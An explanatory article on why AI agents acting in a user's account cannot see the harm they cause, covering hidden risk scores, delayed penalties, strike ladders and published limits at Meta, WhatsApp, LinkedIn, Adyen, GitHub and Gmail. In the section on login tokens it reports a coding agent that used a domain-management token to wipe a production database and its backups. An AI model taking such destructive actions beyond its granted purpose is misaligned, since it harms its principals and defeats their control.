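# Why AI agents cannot see the damage they do to a user's account: hidden risk scores and delayed enforcement

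## Account standing and agents that act in a person's name

Account standing is how an online platform currently regards an account. It determines what the account may do, such as post, sell, advertise or take payments, and whether it stays open. For most of the web's history, the person who held an account also operated it, so its standing reflected that person's own conduct. This is less true when an AI agent operates the account. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), an economics paper on who should control such arrangements, describes agents that work inside a user's account, using the user's existing permissions to compare listings, fill in forms, draft replies and make bookings. The agent's actions go on the user's record, and the user can lose the account over them.

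In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small pottery shop lets an agent run her advertising account. For a month the agent writes ads, copies the ones that sell, and moves budget between them at all hours. The platform accepts every request, about four thousand in all. On day 31 it disables the account and sends a notice citing activity that broke the rules, without identifying any ad, date or action. When the owner asks what went wrong, the agent has only its log to consult, and the log records every request as a success.

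Some restriction notices give little explanation. In *Data Use Checkup*, a thread on Meta's developer forum, Mony quotes one that begins "You're no longer allowed to use Facebook Products to advertise" and rules out new ad or business accounts. The quoted text does not name the action that led to the restriction. Mony had no interest in advertising and saw the notice while trying to complete a check that Meta requires. This single post is weak evidence for anything beyond the notice's wording.

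According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, Meta reviews each ad before it runs, mostly with automated tools and usually within 24 hours. It may review the ad again at any time, including after it has gone live. Meta also monitors advertisers' behavior, in addition to the content of individual ads, and may restrict their accounts because of it. A run of accepted ads therefore shows only that each ad passed review at the time, not that the account is in good standing.

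### What standing is, and what goes with it

The chat platform Discord shows users a version of their account standing. Discord's *Remediation* describes a meter with five levels: good, limited, very limited, at risk, and banned. As violations accumulate, the account loses features, then access for a month or a year, then access permanently. Users can look up active and expired violations on a settings page, according to Discord's *How We Enforce Rules*. Discord weighs each violation by the harm it did, so no fixed number of violations triggers the next penalty.

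Meta's *Account Integrity* policy similarly ties penalties to the severity of the violation, the account's history and the risk to other people, but users get a less complete view of how it works. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, a 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, found that Meta does not publish all the restrictions it can place on an Instagram account before disabling it.

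That decision was the Board's first on a permanent ban, and the Board received more than 750 public comments. People wrote that they had lost friends, contacts and followers, in private life and in business, and that their finances or mental health had suffered. Some said they could not download their own content, and some said they had never received an explanation. Because these complaints came from people who chose to write, they indicate the harm that losing an account can do but are not reliable evidence of how often it happens.

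For an advertiser, the loss includes things that took months to build. Canagon's *Facebook Ad Account Disabled*, one advertiser's page about its own ban, reproduces the list of restrictions that Meta displayed. The advertiser's ads stopped, and it could no longer use or share its audiences (saved groups of people to show ads to) or the Facebook pixel (code on a shop's website that reports visits and purchases to Meta). The pottery shop would lose its ads and much of what it had learned about who buys pots.

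A penalty on one account can also lead to penalties on others. According to the notice in Canagon's case, the ad account was disabled because the person's Facebook account had been restricted. Meta's advertising rules treat the ad account, the Page, the user account and the Business Account that ties them together as separate assets, and any of them can be restricted. If Meta restricts one person, other members of the same business account may still be able to advertise, but a sole trader has no colleagues who could do so. Under the 2024 wording of Meta's *violating networks or associations* policy, an advertiser may also face restrictions because its assets are connected to abusive ones or behave like assets that Meta has already taken down. Meta may also disable a payments account over "unusual activity", and the user then cannot make transactions through Facebook until the matter is resolved.

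The owner also cannot simply start again. Meta's *Evading Enforcement* policy, also in a 2024 version, forbids advertisers from creating new business assets after they have been restricted for policy violations. Several people who wrote to the Oversight Board had tried a new account and lost that one too.

### The terms

The shop owner is the *principal*, the person or firm in whose name and with whose accounts an agent acts. The word comes from agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) uses the word in this sense. It argues that users should generally be free to delegate their access to an AI agent, and notes that agency law also defines when a delegate oversteps. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on the principal's behalf with tools such as a browser. Agents vary widely in how much they do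 between human checks. For this reason, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, treats autonomy as a matter of degree.

Zhang and Xu call a proper delegation "identity-preserving", meaning that the agent represents the account holder but does not replace her as the party to the contract. This makes delegation convenient, because the agent needs no account or reputation of its own. It also means that the agent's actions can damage the account holder's reputation.

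A *risk score* is a platform's estimate, stored as a number or class, of how likely an account is to be abusive or automated. It can be high even for an account that has broken no rule. A *strike* is a recorded rule violation that counts towards a penalty and usually expires. The Oversight Board reports that Meta's strikes expire after a year. The *threshold* is the score or count at which the platform applies a penalty. Meta, for example, disables an account once it reaches a set number of standard strikes or a separate number of severe ones.

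A *rate limit* is a cap on requests or actions per unit of time. It is easy to confuse with a risk-score threshold, but software that exceeds a rate limit usually gets an error immediately, waits, and tries again, while crossing a threshold normally produces no such signal. An agent can stay within every announced rate limit for a month while its principal's account moves steadily towards a ban. If it has learned to treat the absence of errors as a sign that all is well, it has no way of noticing its mistake.

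The *enforcement delay* is the time between the conduct that leads to a penalty and the penalty itself. If the platform disabled the pottery shop's account over ads that the agent copied in its first week, the delay was more than three weeks. *Attribution* means working out which action or actions brought the penalty about. (Security researchers also use the word for tracing an agent back to whoever deployed it, which is a different problem.)

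### Three routes into an account

The first route is an official API (application programming interface), which the platform builds for software to use. According to Zhang and Xu, the platform controls the endpoints (the addresses to which a program may send requests), the rate limits, the data fields, the authentication method and the developer agreement. An agent on this route at least has the formal limits to work from, and the platform knows it is dealing with a program, but neither fact reveals the account's standing to the agent. An ad submitted through an API can fail a later review like any other ad.

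On the second route, a third-party tool, such as a scheduling service or a hosted agent, holds the user's login token, a string that the platform accepts in place of a password. The tool may obtain the token through OAuth, a standard that lets the user grant limited powers and withdraw them. It may instead keep a copy of the user's login session, which lets it do everything the user can do.

A token issued for a narrow purpose can grant more power than its owner realises. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent at PocketOS found a token issued for managing internet domains. The token could also delete live systems, and the agent used it to wipe the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Damage to account standing happens more slowly. A tool the agent uses may retry failed requests, bundle requests or run them on its own schedule, so the platform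 receives a pattern of activity that neither the principal nor the agent chose.

In the third route, the agent operates a browser in the user's own session. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a security paper, describes a loop in which a framework converts the current page into a form the model can read, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the framework carries them out in the browser. The session's cookies authenticate these requests as the user's at every site where she is signed in. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how browser agents leak private information, adds that the agent reuses the same browser profile throughout a session.

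This route requires the least from the platform, which need not offer an API or approve anything, and it probably exposes the principal to the most risk. The agent has no credential of its own that the platform could revoke without affecting the account, and no developer documentation that sets out usage limits. Because the session covers every signed-in site, an agent that behaves the same way on each one can put several accounts at risk in an afternoon.

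On all three routes, the platform's most direct remedy is to act against the account. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Owns This Agent?* that agents work through many of the same accounts, networks and APIs as people and leave much the same metadata. A service receiving the traffic can tell from it which account sent it, but not which company's model produced it, who configured the agent, or whether the operator meant harm. In one of the paper's examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent swamps another firm's API, although its operator only wanted prices.

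### Why the agent cannot see the damage

The pottery shop's trouble has three parts: the score is hidden, the evidence adds up, and the penalty comes late.

Neither the agent nor the user it acts for can see the score. The platform returns the result of each request (ad created, budget changed), not an assessment of the account. Discord's meter is a partial exception, but it shows only violations that Discord has already recorded, so it would not show a suspicion that has not yet become a violation.

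The evidence against an account builds up over many actions that are each allowed, such as copying an ad or changing a budget at three in the morning. A platform that reviews weeks of an advertiser's behaviour may still find that two hundred copies and a thousand small changes resemble the activity of accounts it has banned. There may then be no single bad action for the owner to find.

Because the penalty comes late, the agent may have repeated the harmful pattern hundreds of times by day 31, and the session in which the pattern began may be long closed. The quiet month can also falsely reassure the owner. Wang and colleagues found that failures that build up over time are rarely visible in a single exchange, and they list a long uneventful record among the safeguards that people wrongly rely on. Their examples are a driver who had stopped supervising his car's autopilot and permissions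 that stayed in place after they were no longer needed. None of their twelve types of failure is a penalty from an outside platform, so applying their point to account standing is an analogy, though a close one. Some users report suspensions after using agents.

The harm comes from the combination of a hidden score, a delayed penalty and a decision based on many actions. If the agent could read the score, it could slow down as the number rose, however late the penalty. If the penalty came at once, the agent would at least know to stop, even without knowing the score. If a single action caused the penalty, a careful reader of the log might find it weeks later. Together, the three obstacles leave the agent with no warning to act on and the owner with little evidence of what went wrong.

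A single, plainly forbidden act is much easier to deal with when the platform blocks it at once. If an agent submits an ad for cigarettes, Meta's review rejects it before it runs because Meta bans tobacco ads, and the agent can read the rejection and drop the idea. The most serious single violations, which the Oversight Board calls the "one and done" track, are also easier to trace, even when the platform is slow. In the Board's case, an Instagram account had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after she had complained twice through employees she knew, but it was clear which posts had cost the man his account. The shop owner can read every line of her agent's log without finding such a clear violation.

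## How platforms add up signals into an account score

The pottery shop's log contains only what the agent did. A platform that scores the account can also use the device and network behind each request, complaints from other users, and other accounts that share the owner's phone number or bank details. Scoring systems vary, but the documented ones follow roughly the same steps. The platform collects signals, which are facts that are more common among abusive accounts than ordinary ones. It combines them using weights that people set or a model trained on past cases. It stores the result with the account as a number or category, and recalculates it as new evidence arrives.

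Operators publish little about how they combine signals into an account score, and much of what they have published is several years old. The fullest first-hand descriptions come from WhatsApp (2019), Facebook (2020 and 2021), LinkedIn (2021, with a patent from 2024), and the current help pages of the games company Valve and the payments company Adyen. The WhatsApp, Facebook and LinkedIn documents mostly describe systems from before browser agents were common, and those systems may have changed a great deal since.

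### The signals

WhatsApp has to judge accounts mainly by their behaviour because end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading their messages. In *Stopping Abuse* (2019), a white paper on bulk and automated messaging, the company says its systems evaluate hundreds of factors, but it describes only some of them.

Speed and volume are the simplest signals. If an account tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, WhatsApp considers it almost certainly abusive and bans it automatically. The company also checks for signs of human use that a program may not produce, such as the typing indicator at the top of a chat. An account that keeps sending messages without triggering the indicator risks a ban. Working slowly does not fully protect an account, because WhatsApp also bans accounts for suspicious group behaviour even when their activity rates are low.

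Some signals exist before an account has done anything. WhatsApp treats a new account as more suspicious if known abusers have recently used the same computer network, and it checks whether anyone has recently abused a similar phone number. Roughly 20 per cent of its bans happened at registration.

WhatsApp also counts user complaints, weighting them by the relationship between the two parties. It gives more weight to a report about a first message from an unknown number than to one about someone who did not start the conversation, because a group could organise false reports to get a person banned. At the time of the paper, WhatsApp had 1.5 billion monthly users and was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated behaviour. More than 75 per cent of those accounts had no recent user reports. A lack of customer complaints is therefore weak evidence that a principal's account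 is safe.

A new account that messages dozens of people who do not have its number saved may be starting a spam attack, or its owner could be telling friends about a new phone number. WhatsApp decides by checking the account's record, including how suspicious its registration was. Two people could give the same agent the same instructions and get different results if one of them registered on a network with a bad reputation.

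Valve collects different signals for Trust Factor, which it uses to choose opponents and teammates in the shooting game Counter-Strike. Valve announced the system in November 2017, according to Game Informer's *Valve Instituting Steam-Wide "Trust Factor" System For Counter-Strike* (2017). PC Gamer's *Valve's new CS:GO matchmaking system considers your overall behavior on Steam* quotes Valve as naming hours played, how often a player was reported for cheating, and time spent on other games in the same Steam account among the inputs. Steam Support's *CS2* page adds a phone number and the player's rank. Valve withholds the full list and offers players no way to check their own Trust Factor. It said that matches made this way produced fewer reports, but this is a company's claim about its own product and does not show how often the system misjudges a player.

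### Adyen's Score, from signal to number

Adyen handles payments for platforms that have their own sellers, such as marketplaces. Adyen's *Identify and mitigate user risk* explains how its Score product rates those sellers, and gives more detail about the arithmetic than most operators do.

The process begins with rules. A rule triggers when a seller's data or transactions meet some condition, and Adyen then attaches a risk signal to that seller. The rules come in four types:

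| Type of rule | Who defines it | Example of a signal | When Adyen updates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity details ("know your customer", or KYC) | Adyen | Two sellers have the same bank account | In real time |
| Transactions | Adyen | Card issuers refuse an unusual number of payments and indicate fraud | Daily |
| High-risk lists | The platform | A seller's bank account is on a list taken from confirmed fraudsters | In real time |
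| Custom conditions | The platform | A seller meets every condition the platform has set | In real time |

Each signal has a weight that reflects how serious the problem would be if it were real. Adyen combines the weighted signals into a score from 0 to 100 for each seller. A platform can change the weights, add its own signals, and set a rule's effect on the score to none, low, medium, high or maximum. Adyen's guide does not give the formula, so an outsider cannot work out how many low-impact signals equal one high-impact signal.

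Suppose the pottery shop sells through a marketplace that uses Adyen's Score. The owner's agent runs a flash sale, and orders arrive much faster than usual. An unusually high number of transactions can produce a signal for possible collusion between buyer and seller. Adyen updates transaction signals daily, so the sale might not raise the shop's score until the next day, after the agent has recorded a success and closed the session.

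A score of 100 means a high possibility of fraud, but Adyen warns that it does not confirm fraud. Adyen's *Identify and mitigate account holder risk*, the guide to an older version of the product, defines the score as the "degree of unusualness" of a seller's activities. By that definition, an agent could raise an honest shop's score by making its activity very unusual.

Reaching a score of 100 triggers no automatic action. The platform's staff can review the case and then block payouts, suspend the account or close it. They can also set a particular rule to trigger an automatic action, such as a stricter identity check or a stop on payouts. The seller may then lose access to her money because of one rule, whatever her total score.

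Marketplace staff with the right role can see all of this in Adyen's control panel, the Customer Area. Adyen can also notify the marketplace's server when a new signal appears. The guide describes no such view for the seller, and so none for an agent logged in as the seller. More sellers will soon have such a score. Adyen includes Score by default for platforms created after October 2024 and plans to start enabling it for all merchants on Adyen for Platforms on 31 October 2026.

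### Models that learn the weights

People can set weights by hand for a few dozen rules, but when a system has hundreds or thousands of signals, operators usually train a model on accounts they have already judged. WhatsApp describes training a model on features (the signals) and labels (marks that separate the worst offenders from regular users) to estimate whether an account is likely to be banned. If WhatsApp used to catch a certain kind of spammer after 50 messages, a model trained on those accounts can catch the next one sooner. Retraining could also lead to a ban in June on an agent's user for a pattern that caused no trouble in March.

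LinkedIn's approach pays attention to the order of actions as well as their number. In LinkedIn's *Using deep learning to detect abusive sequences of member activity* (2021), the company reports that it had put a model into production that works directly on sequences of members' requests. Microsoft's *Deep learning to detect abusive sequences of user activity in online network*, a patent that Verbus and Wang (2024) obtained for LinkedIn's parent company, sets out the steps:

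1. The system replaces each request with a token for its type, such as "search" or "profile view", and keeps the tokens in their original order.
2. It adds a number for how common that type of request is among all users over some period, four days in the patent's example. The most common type gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on.
3. One layer of a neural network picks out short suspicious runs of requests, wherever they occur in the sequence.
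4. The system adds the time gaps between requests. A further network, of a kind that reads a sequence in order and retains some memory of the earlier part, then produces an "abuse score".

Some requests in the sequence don't correspond to anything a user would see on the page. An agent's log of its own clicks and keystrokes would leave them out, so even a perfect log would not match the record that LinkedIn scores.

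The model also needs labelled examples, which are hard to get for scraping (the automated collection of data from a site) because human reviewers can't easily recognise it at scale. The patent describes generating the labels with an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers. It splits the data at random points, such as above or below 40 profile views, until each case is on its own. Unusual cases take fewer splits to isolate. The score is usually calculated as 2^(−h/c), where h is the average number of splits it takes to isolate the case and c is the expected number for a data set of that size. A case that takes the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one that takes a quarter as many scores about 0.84.

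Verbus (2021), in *Preventing Abuse Using Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, describes LinkedIn's use of this method on invitations, messages, searches, profile scraping and InMails (LinkedIn's paid messages). His chart of a normal day contains a cluster of "real members using automation tools". Two of these members each performed only about 30 actions, at a constant rate. They seem to have been detected because of their regular timing and their resemblance to other accounts. Verbus notes that shared patterns can expose accounts that give little signal individually.

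This is probably the closest documented case to a user whose agent operates their account. The members were real people, and the patent also names users who automate their accounts with browser extensions as a source of scraping. LinkedIn added a safeguard in 2021. According to Verbus's slides, LinkedIn uses the raw outlier score only for measurement. High-confidence outliers become training examples for other models, and LinkedIn checks the fairness of those models partly through members' appeals. Even so, a model trained on such labels will partly learn to treat unusual behaviour as abusive.

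### Facebook's model and its measured accuracy

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) is the most complete published description of a large account-scoring system. It describes a Facebook model that had been scoring active accounts across the network for more than two years. The model uses more than 20,000 features per account, all drawn from the people, devices and other things linked to the account. An attacker can't control these features as easily as he can control how many friend requests his own account sends. They include how many requests all of the account's friends send, how old the friends' accounts are, and who else has used the same device or IP address.

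The researchers left the account's own direct traits out of the model. In an earlier spam model, one such trait (whether the user had posted a link) carried so much weight that the model flagged almost everyone who posted links. Other Facebook systems do score behaviour directly. *TIES* (2020), for example, describes a Facebook model that combines fixed traits with interactions over time, and lists fake accounts and risk in ad payments among the model's uses. Either kind of model could be used to score the pottery shop's advertising account.

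Deep Entity Classification learns in two stages. A neural network first trains on over 30 million approximate labels, which come from user reports, simple rules and known attacks. Human reviewers checked a sample of these labels and found that 90 to 95 per cent were right. The network compresses the thousands of features into a short list of numbers. A smaller model then trains on that list and 240,000 labels from human reviewers. It scores each account for each type of abuse, such as spam or fake identity. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the compression makes the model's decisions hard to understand. Facebook's engineers may therefore be unable to tell which of an account's connections raised its score.

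Xu and colleagues first tested the model on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, which made them hard to classify. At 95 per cent precision, meaning that human reviewers also judged 95 per cent of the flagged accounts abusive, the model caught half of the abusive accounts. A model that used only the accounts' own behaviour never reached that precision. On a random sample of 16,000 accounts, which included easy cases, the full model caught 98.1 per cent of the abusive accounts at the same precision.

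Over a month of live operation, the model's precision stayed at or above 97 per cent and was often above 98. This result is more informative than the one from the test on hard cases, which used equal numbers of abusive and benign accounts, because high precision is harder to reach when few accounts are abusive. The researchers estimate that the model cut the share of abusive accounts on Facebook by 27 per cent, from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent.

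These results are good, but the model could still have made many mistakes because it had led to action against hundreds of millions of accounts. If 2 per cent of the decisions were wrong, even 200 million decisions would include 4 million errors. Facebook lets people whose accounts the model flags complete a challenge or ask for human review, which presumably corrects some of these errors.

It is also unclear how well the figures apply to the user an agent acts for. Xu and colleagues designed the model for fake and hijacked accounts, and left real users who break the rules to other systems. Most of the accounts Facebook removes have no real history to lose. In slides for the same paper, Xu and colleagues report that Facebook took down 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the fourth quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration. High average precision across that population is weak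 evidence about the error rate for a five-year-old shop whose owner has recently started using an agent.

### Requests, sessions and accounts

These systems differ in whether they score a request, a session or an account. A request score estimates whether a program sent that one request. A session score covers a run of requests, and LinkedIn's abuse score is close to this because it rates a sequence. An account score, such as Adyen's, Facebook's or Valve's Trust Factor, stays with the account between sessions.

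If a site scored only requests or sessions, an agent that had behaved badly could close the browser and start again. An account score prevents this because the platform keeps Monday's record, even though the agent may begin Tuesday's session with no memory of it. Platforms can also use scores for short periods of activity to judge an account over a longer period. LinkedIn's patent describes a store of members' past actions that its systems can analyse in real time or much later.

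Changes in an account's score are hard to follow from outside the platform. Rescoring a Facebook account after every action was impractical, so Xu and colleagues set a "cool-down period" between calculations, which grew longer as the account spent more time active on the platform. They reasoned that older accounts had already passed many checks. As a result, the model may take longer to detect a change in an established account, such as an agent starting to use it. Each calculation also uses a new random sample of the account's connections, up to 50 for any one feature, so the score can shift slightly even when the owner has done nothing new.

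Old evidence loses weight in several ways, and the operators do not publish a rate for any of them. WhatsApp checks whether abusers have used a network "recently" but does not say how far back it looks. Valve advises players with a low Trust Factor to keep playing legitimately, because more play gives the system more information. At Adyen, the platform's staff can mute a mistaken signal for a week, a month, a year or indefinitely, but the guide does not specify whether an unmuted signal expires on its own. Strikes are easier to plan around, since they often have a published expiry date. With a risk score, a principal who stops using an agent today cannot tell whether the account was harmed or, if it was, when it will recover.

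### How linking spreads a score

Linking accounts lets one account's conduct affect another's score. Adyen compares the identity details of all the sellers on a platform and groups sellers who have details in common. A risk signal for one member applies to the whole group, and every member gets the same score.

In Adyen's example, user A has a score of 20. User B then signs up with the same bank account number. Adyen links the two users and sets B's score to 100. This raises the group's score to 100, and A's score with it, even though A has done nothing in the meantime.

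Suppose the pottery shop's owner has a second shop on the same marketplace, for glassware, which she runs herself, without the agent, and which pays into the same bank account. If her agent attracts risk signals at the pottery shop, the glassware shop gets them too. If the marketplace suspends the pottery shop and she opens another with the same bank account, the shared account counts heavily against the new shop. Adyen gives a match with a previously suspended user as an example of a signal that strongly raises the score.

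Adyen lets marketplace staff limit the damage by excluding a shared detail from linking, for instance when several unrelated sellers use one registration address, or by marking linked accounts as trusted. The account owner depends on someone at the marketplace noticing the problem and choosing to do this.

In Facebook's model, one account affects another's score less directly. The model examines entities such as devices and IP addresses, so accounts that share them contribute to one another's features. Xu and colleagues considered whether an attacker could get an innocent person banned by surrounding her with abusive accounts, and concluded that one bad connection would not be enough. An agent could create more than one, though. If a hosted service runs hundreds of customers' accounts from the same few IP addresses, the model may connect each account to the others. No operator has documented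 such a case, but the design would allow it.

Valve links players only while they play together. Steam Support explains that when friends queue as a party, the system uses the lowest Trust Factor among them. Some players see a warning that a friend's lower Trust Factor will affect the match "slightly" or "significantly". A player can learn something about his own hidden Trust Factor from his friends' warnings, which is more than most platforms allow.

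None of these documents describes a single account score that unrelated companies share. Adyen groups the users of one platform, although its fraud detection also uses transaction data from around the world.

### What operators have not published

The published information has large gaps even for the systems described here. Adyen explains its process without giving numerical default weights. WhatsApp mentions hundreds of factors but describes perhaps a dozen. It reports how many accounts it bans and calls mistaken bans "rare", but gives no error rate. Verbus's slides explain how LinkedIn estimates precision and recall but omit the results. Facebook's accuracy figures are at least five years old and cover only one of several models.

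Most platforms disclose less than this. Meta, for instance, does not say in its advertising policies which model monitors advertisers' behaviour, how far back its data goes or how often it is wrong. An agent's developer can learn from the published systems what kinds of evidence platforms collect, but not how many ad copies or 3 a.m. budget changes the pottery shop's account could have survived.

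## Thresholds and the steps from warning to ban

A risk score does nothing to an account until the platform acts on it. Platforms usually act when the score crosses a threshold, and often set several thresholds with increasingly harsh penalties. A common order is a warning, then slower service or the loss of some features, then reduced visibility, then a suspension for a fixed time, and finally permanent removal. A platform may skip some steps, and a serious violation can lead straight to permanent removal.

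Some of these penalties are much easier for an agent to notice than others. A warning normally goes to the account holder by e-mail or on a notifications page, and an agent that manages ads may never open either. A slowdown tends to produce errors, which appear in the agent's log. The agent notices the loss of a feature only when it tries to use that feature. Reduced visibility is probably the hardest to notice because requests keep succeeding. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* warns, for example, that Gmail may deliver a sender's messages to spam folders. If that happened to the pottery shop's newsletter, the agent's log would record it as sent, though few customers would see it.

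### Why the cost jumps

Suppose the pottery shop's ads bring in £200 a day, and the platform disables any account whose risk score reaches 80. If the agent copies an ad and the score rises from 40 to 41, the owner loses nothing, but if the same copy raises the score from 79 to 80, she loses £200 a day and her saved audiences. The expected cost of one more action is p × L, where p is the chance that the action raises the score to the threshold and L is the loss from the ban. The owner can estimate L, but neither she nor the agent can see p.

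An agent can't tell from a lack of penalties alone whether its risk is rising or falling. Suppose that each copied ad adds one point, that the platform bans the account as soon as it reaches the threshold, and that the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,000. After n copies without a ban, the chance that the next copy triggers one is 1/(1,000 − n). That is 0.1 per cent for the first copy, 1 per cent after 900 copies and 10 per cent after 990. Under other assumptions, the estimated risk falls over time. For example, if the agent doesn't know whether the platform counts copies at all, a month without penalties is some evidence that it doesn't.

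Milder penalties before a ban spread the harm over several steps. If the platform sent a warning at a risk score of 60 and stopped the ads for a week at 70, the owner would have two chances to correct the agent while the harm was still fairly small.

### Meta's strikes

Meta publishes a ladder of this kind for Facebook accounts that post content against its Community Standards. These rules are separate from its advertising rules, so they would affect the pottery shop only if the agent also posted for the owner. Meta's *Restricting accounts* sets out the usual penalties, and "creating content" there includes commenting and making new Pages:

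| Strikes | Usual penalty on Facebook |
|---|---|
| 1 | A warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of specific features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No creating content for one day |
| 8 | No creating content for 3 days |
| 9 | No creating content for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No creating content for 30 days |

Because strikes expire after a year, their frequency matters as much as their number. An account that gets one strike every two months has about six at any time and loses only some features. An account that gets one a month reaches ten in the tenth month. An agent that misreads a rule and gets a strike every week would reach ten in ten weeks.

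The Oversight Board reports that Meta gives no strikes for most violations in content posted more than 90 days ago, though the limit is four years for more severe violations. A post from an agent's first week could therefore still bring an ordinary strike almost three months later.

Meta's earlier rules quickly led to month-long blocks, according to Fortune (2023), and Monika Bickert, Meta's vice president of content policy, conceded that some well-meaning people had ended up in "Facebook jail" without understanding what they had done wrong. In 2023 Meta moved the heavier penalties to the seventh strike. Meta reasoned that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, Silicon Republic reported. Meta's *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023) also mentions feedback from the company's civil rights auditors, who wanted penalties to be more proportionate.

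That reasoning depends on whoever broke the rule reading the explanation. If an agent wrote the post, the warning may reach an owner who doesn't know which post it concerns, and the agent may start its next session without having seen the warning.

Meta's pages also give conflicting thresholds. Meta's *Disabling accounts* page, updated in July 2025, says that after five strikes a user may get further 30-day restrictions or lose the account. Under the penalty scale on another Meta page, a user with six strikes has lost a few features and would not get a 30-day restriction until the tenth strike. An agent that read both pages before posting would not know which threshold to plan for. The Oversight Board criticised the contradiction in June 2026, but the five-strike wording was still on the page in July.

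### The Oversight Board's decision on a disabled account

The Oversight Board made that criticism in its decision on the Instagram account that had threatened a journalist. It took up the case in January 2026, after Meta referred five posts the account had made between December 2024 and July 2025. The account had more than 70,000 followers. The Board upheld the ban because of the threats. The case did not involve AI agents, but it is useful here because Meta had to explain how it gets from violations to a ban.

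Meta has separate thresholds for standard and severe strikes, but its staff can also disable an account for a single "egregious" violation after reviewing the case. According to the Oversight Board, the Instagram account was close to the strike threshold but had not crossed it when Meta's experts reviewed it, and Meta disabled it because of the threats. So even a principal who knew the exact number of strikes allowed could not rely on staying below it to avoid a ban. The Board also found it hard to tell from Meta's published examples where a "severe" violation ends and an "egregious" one begins.

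Before the ban, Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only stopped the account from broadcasting live video. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can do this, and many of them never do. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so the penalty went straight from losing live video to losing the account permanently.

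If the pottery shop's agent posted photographs to Instagram, ten restrictions like these would not interrupt its work. Its requests might not start failing until after the ban. The Board suggested that Meta could instead stop such users from posting for a set period, for example by making the account read-only. An agent would notice that penalty the first time it tried to post.

According to the Board's description of Meta's process, the account holder should have received a notice linking to the relevant policy and a warning against further breaches after each violation. Digital Rights Foundation's *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026), submitted as a comment on the case, disputes that such notices are reliable. It claims that users often do not learn which post brought a strike or which rule they broke, but gives no figures.

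Most of the more than 750 public comments came from people who did not understand why Meta was banning them or thought the reason was wrong. Some said that strangers had broken into their accounts and used them before the ban. A person who uses an AI agent might also lose an account over actions that were not their own, although they chose to give the agent access.

The Board found that delay had made matters worse for the account holder as well as for the journalist. Meta dealt with several of the account holder's violations only when its staff reviewed his whole account. If it had acted sooner, he might have understood what he was doing wrong and had time to change. Escalating penalties give users little warning if the platform finds the early violations late.

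The Board issued no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. One of the principles it offered the industry was that companies should publish the threshold for each penalty, including permanent removal.

### Published limits and what they leave out

Some services publish numbers that an agent could check before it acts. GitHub, which hosts software projects, publishes limits on requests, Gmail publishes limits on spam complaints, and Amazon shows its sellers a score. An agent that obeyed all the published figures could still get its user penalized on any of these services.

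GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, as it stood in July 2026, describes two sets of limits. The primary limit is normally 5,000 requests an hour for a logged-in user. Each response includes the number of requests left and the time the count resets, so an agent can easily keep track.

GitHub's secondary limits are meant to prevent abuse. They allow at most 100 requests at once and 900 points a minute on this API, where most requests that read data count as one point and most that change data count as five. In general, a user may make no more than 80 requests that create content a minute, and no more than 500 an hour. An agent that filed 80 bug reports a minute would reach the hourly limit in just over six minutes, with about 4,500 requests left under its primary limit.

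An agent that counted its own requests would get an incomplete total, because GitHub also counts content that the principal creates by hand on the website. Some types of request have lower limits, or use a number of points that GitHub keeps private. GitHub may also apply a secondary limit "for undisclosed reasons". It offers no way to check how close a user is to any secondary limit, and a request to check the primary limit can count towards a secondary one.

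When an agent exceeds a secondary limit, GitHub notifies it with an error. This does little harm if the agent then waits. If it keeps sending requests, GitHub may ban the integration (the tool that connects to GitHub). GitHub doesn't say how many further requests would lead to a ban, so the agent has to guess how close it is to one.

Gmail's spam-rate limits apply to the sending domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. The spam rate is roughly the share of messages delivered to inboxes that recipients mark as spam. Google asks senders to keep it below 0.1 per cent and never let it reach 0.3 per cent. If the pottery shop's agent sends a newsletter to 6,000 Gmail users and every copy reaches an inbox, six complaints put the rate at 0.1 per cent and 18 put it at 0.3 per cent.

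For bulk senders to Gmail, the harm grows more gradually than with a ban. A spam rate above 0.1 per cent already hurts delivery, and a rate of 0.3 per cent or more hurts it further. Above 0.3 per cent, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

Gmail also permanently classifies anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours as a bulk sender. Bulk senders have to meet extra requirements, such as including a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing messages. The agent's newsletter would cross this threshold in one afternoon, and crossing it would not in itself cause any message to fail. Google publishes the number, so a careful agent could count the addresses and ask the owner before sending.

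After sending, the agent could look up the spam rate in Postmaster Tools, Google's dashboards for senders. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, updates usually take up to a day, and some data may be missing when a sender's volume is low. The rate can also be misleading, because when Gmail starts sending most of a domain's messages to spam, fewer people see them in their inboxes and complain. The rate then falls and may drop to zero. An agent that watched only this number would conclude that complaints had stopped and might send more.

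Postmaster Tools has also shown a rating of the sender's reputation, from bad to high, which would help an agent spot this mistake. EmailKarma reported in 2025 that Google was retiring the reputation dashboards along with the old version of the tool. Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) reported in November that Google had delayed the final shutdown, and Google's help page still described the ratings in August 2026. Gmail will presumably keep rating senders whether or not it shows them the ratings.

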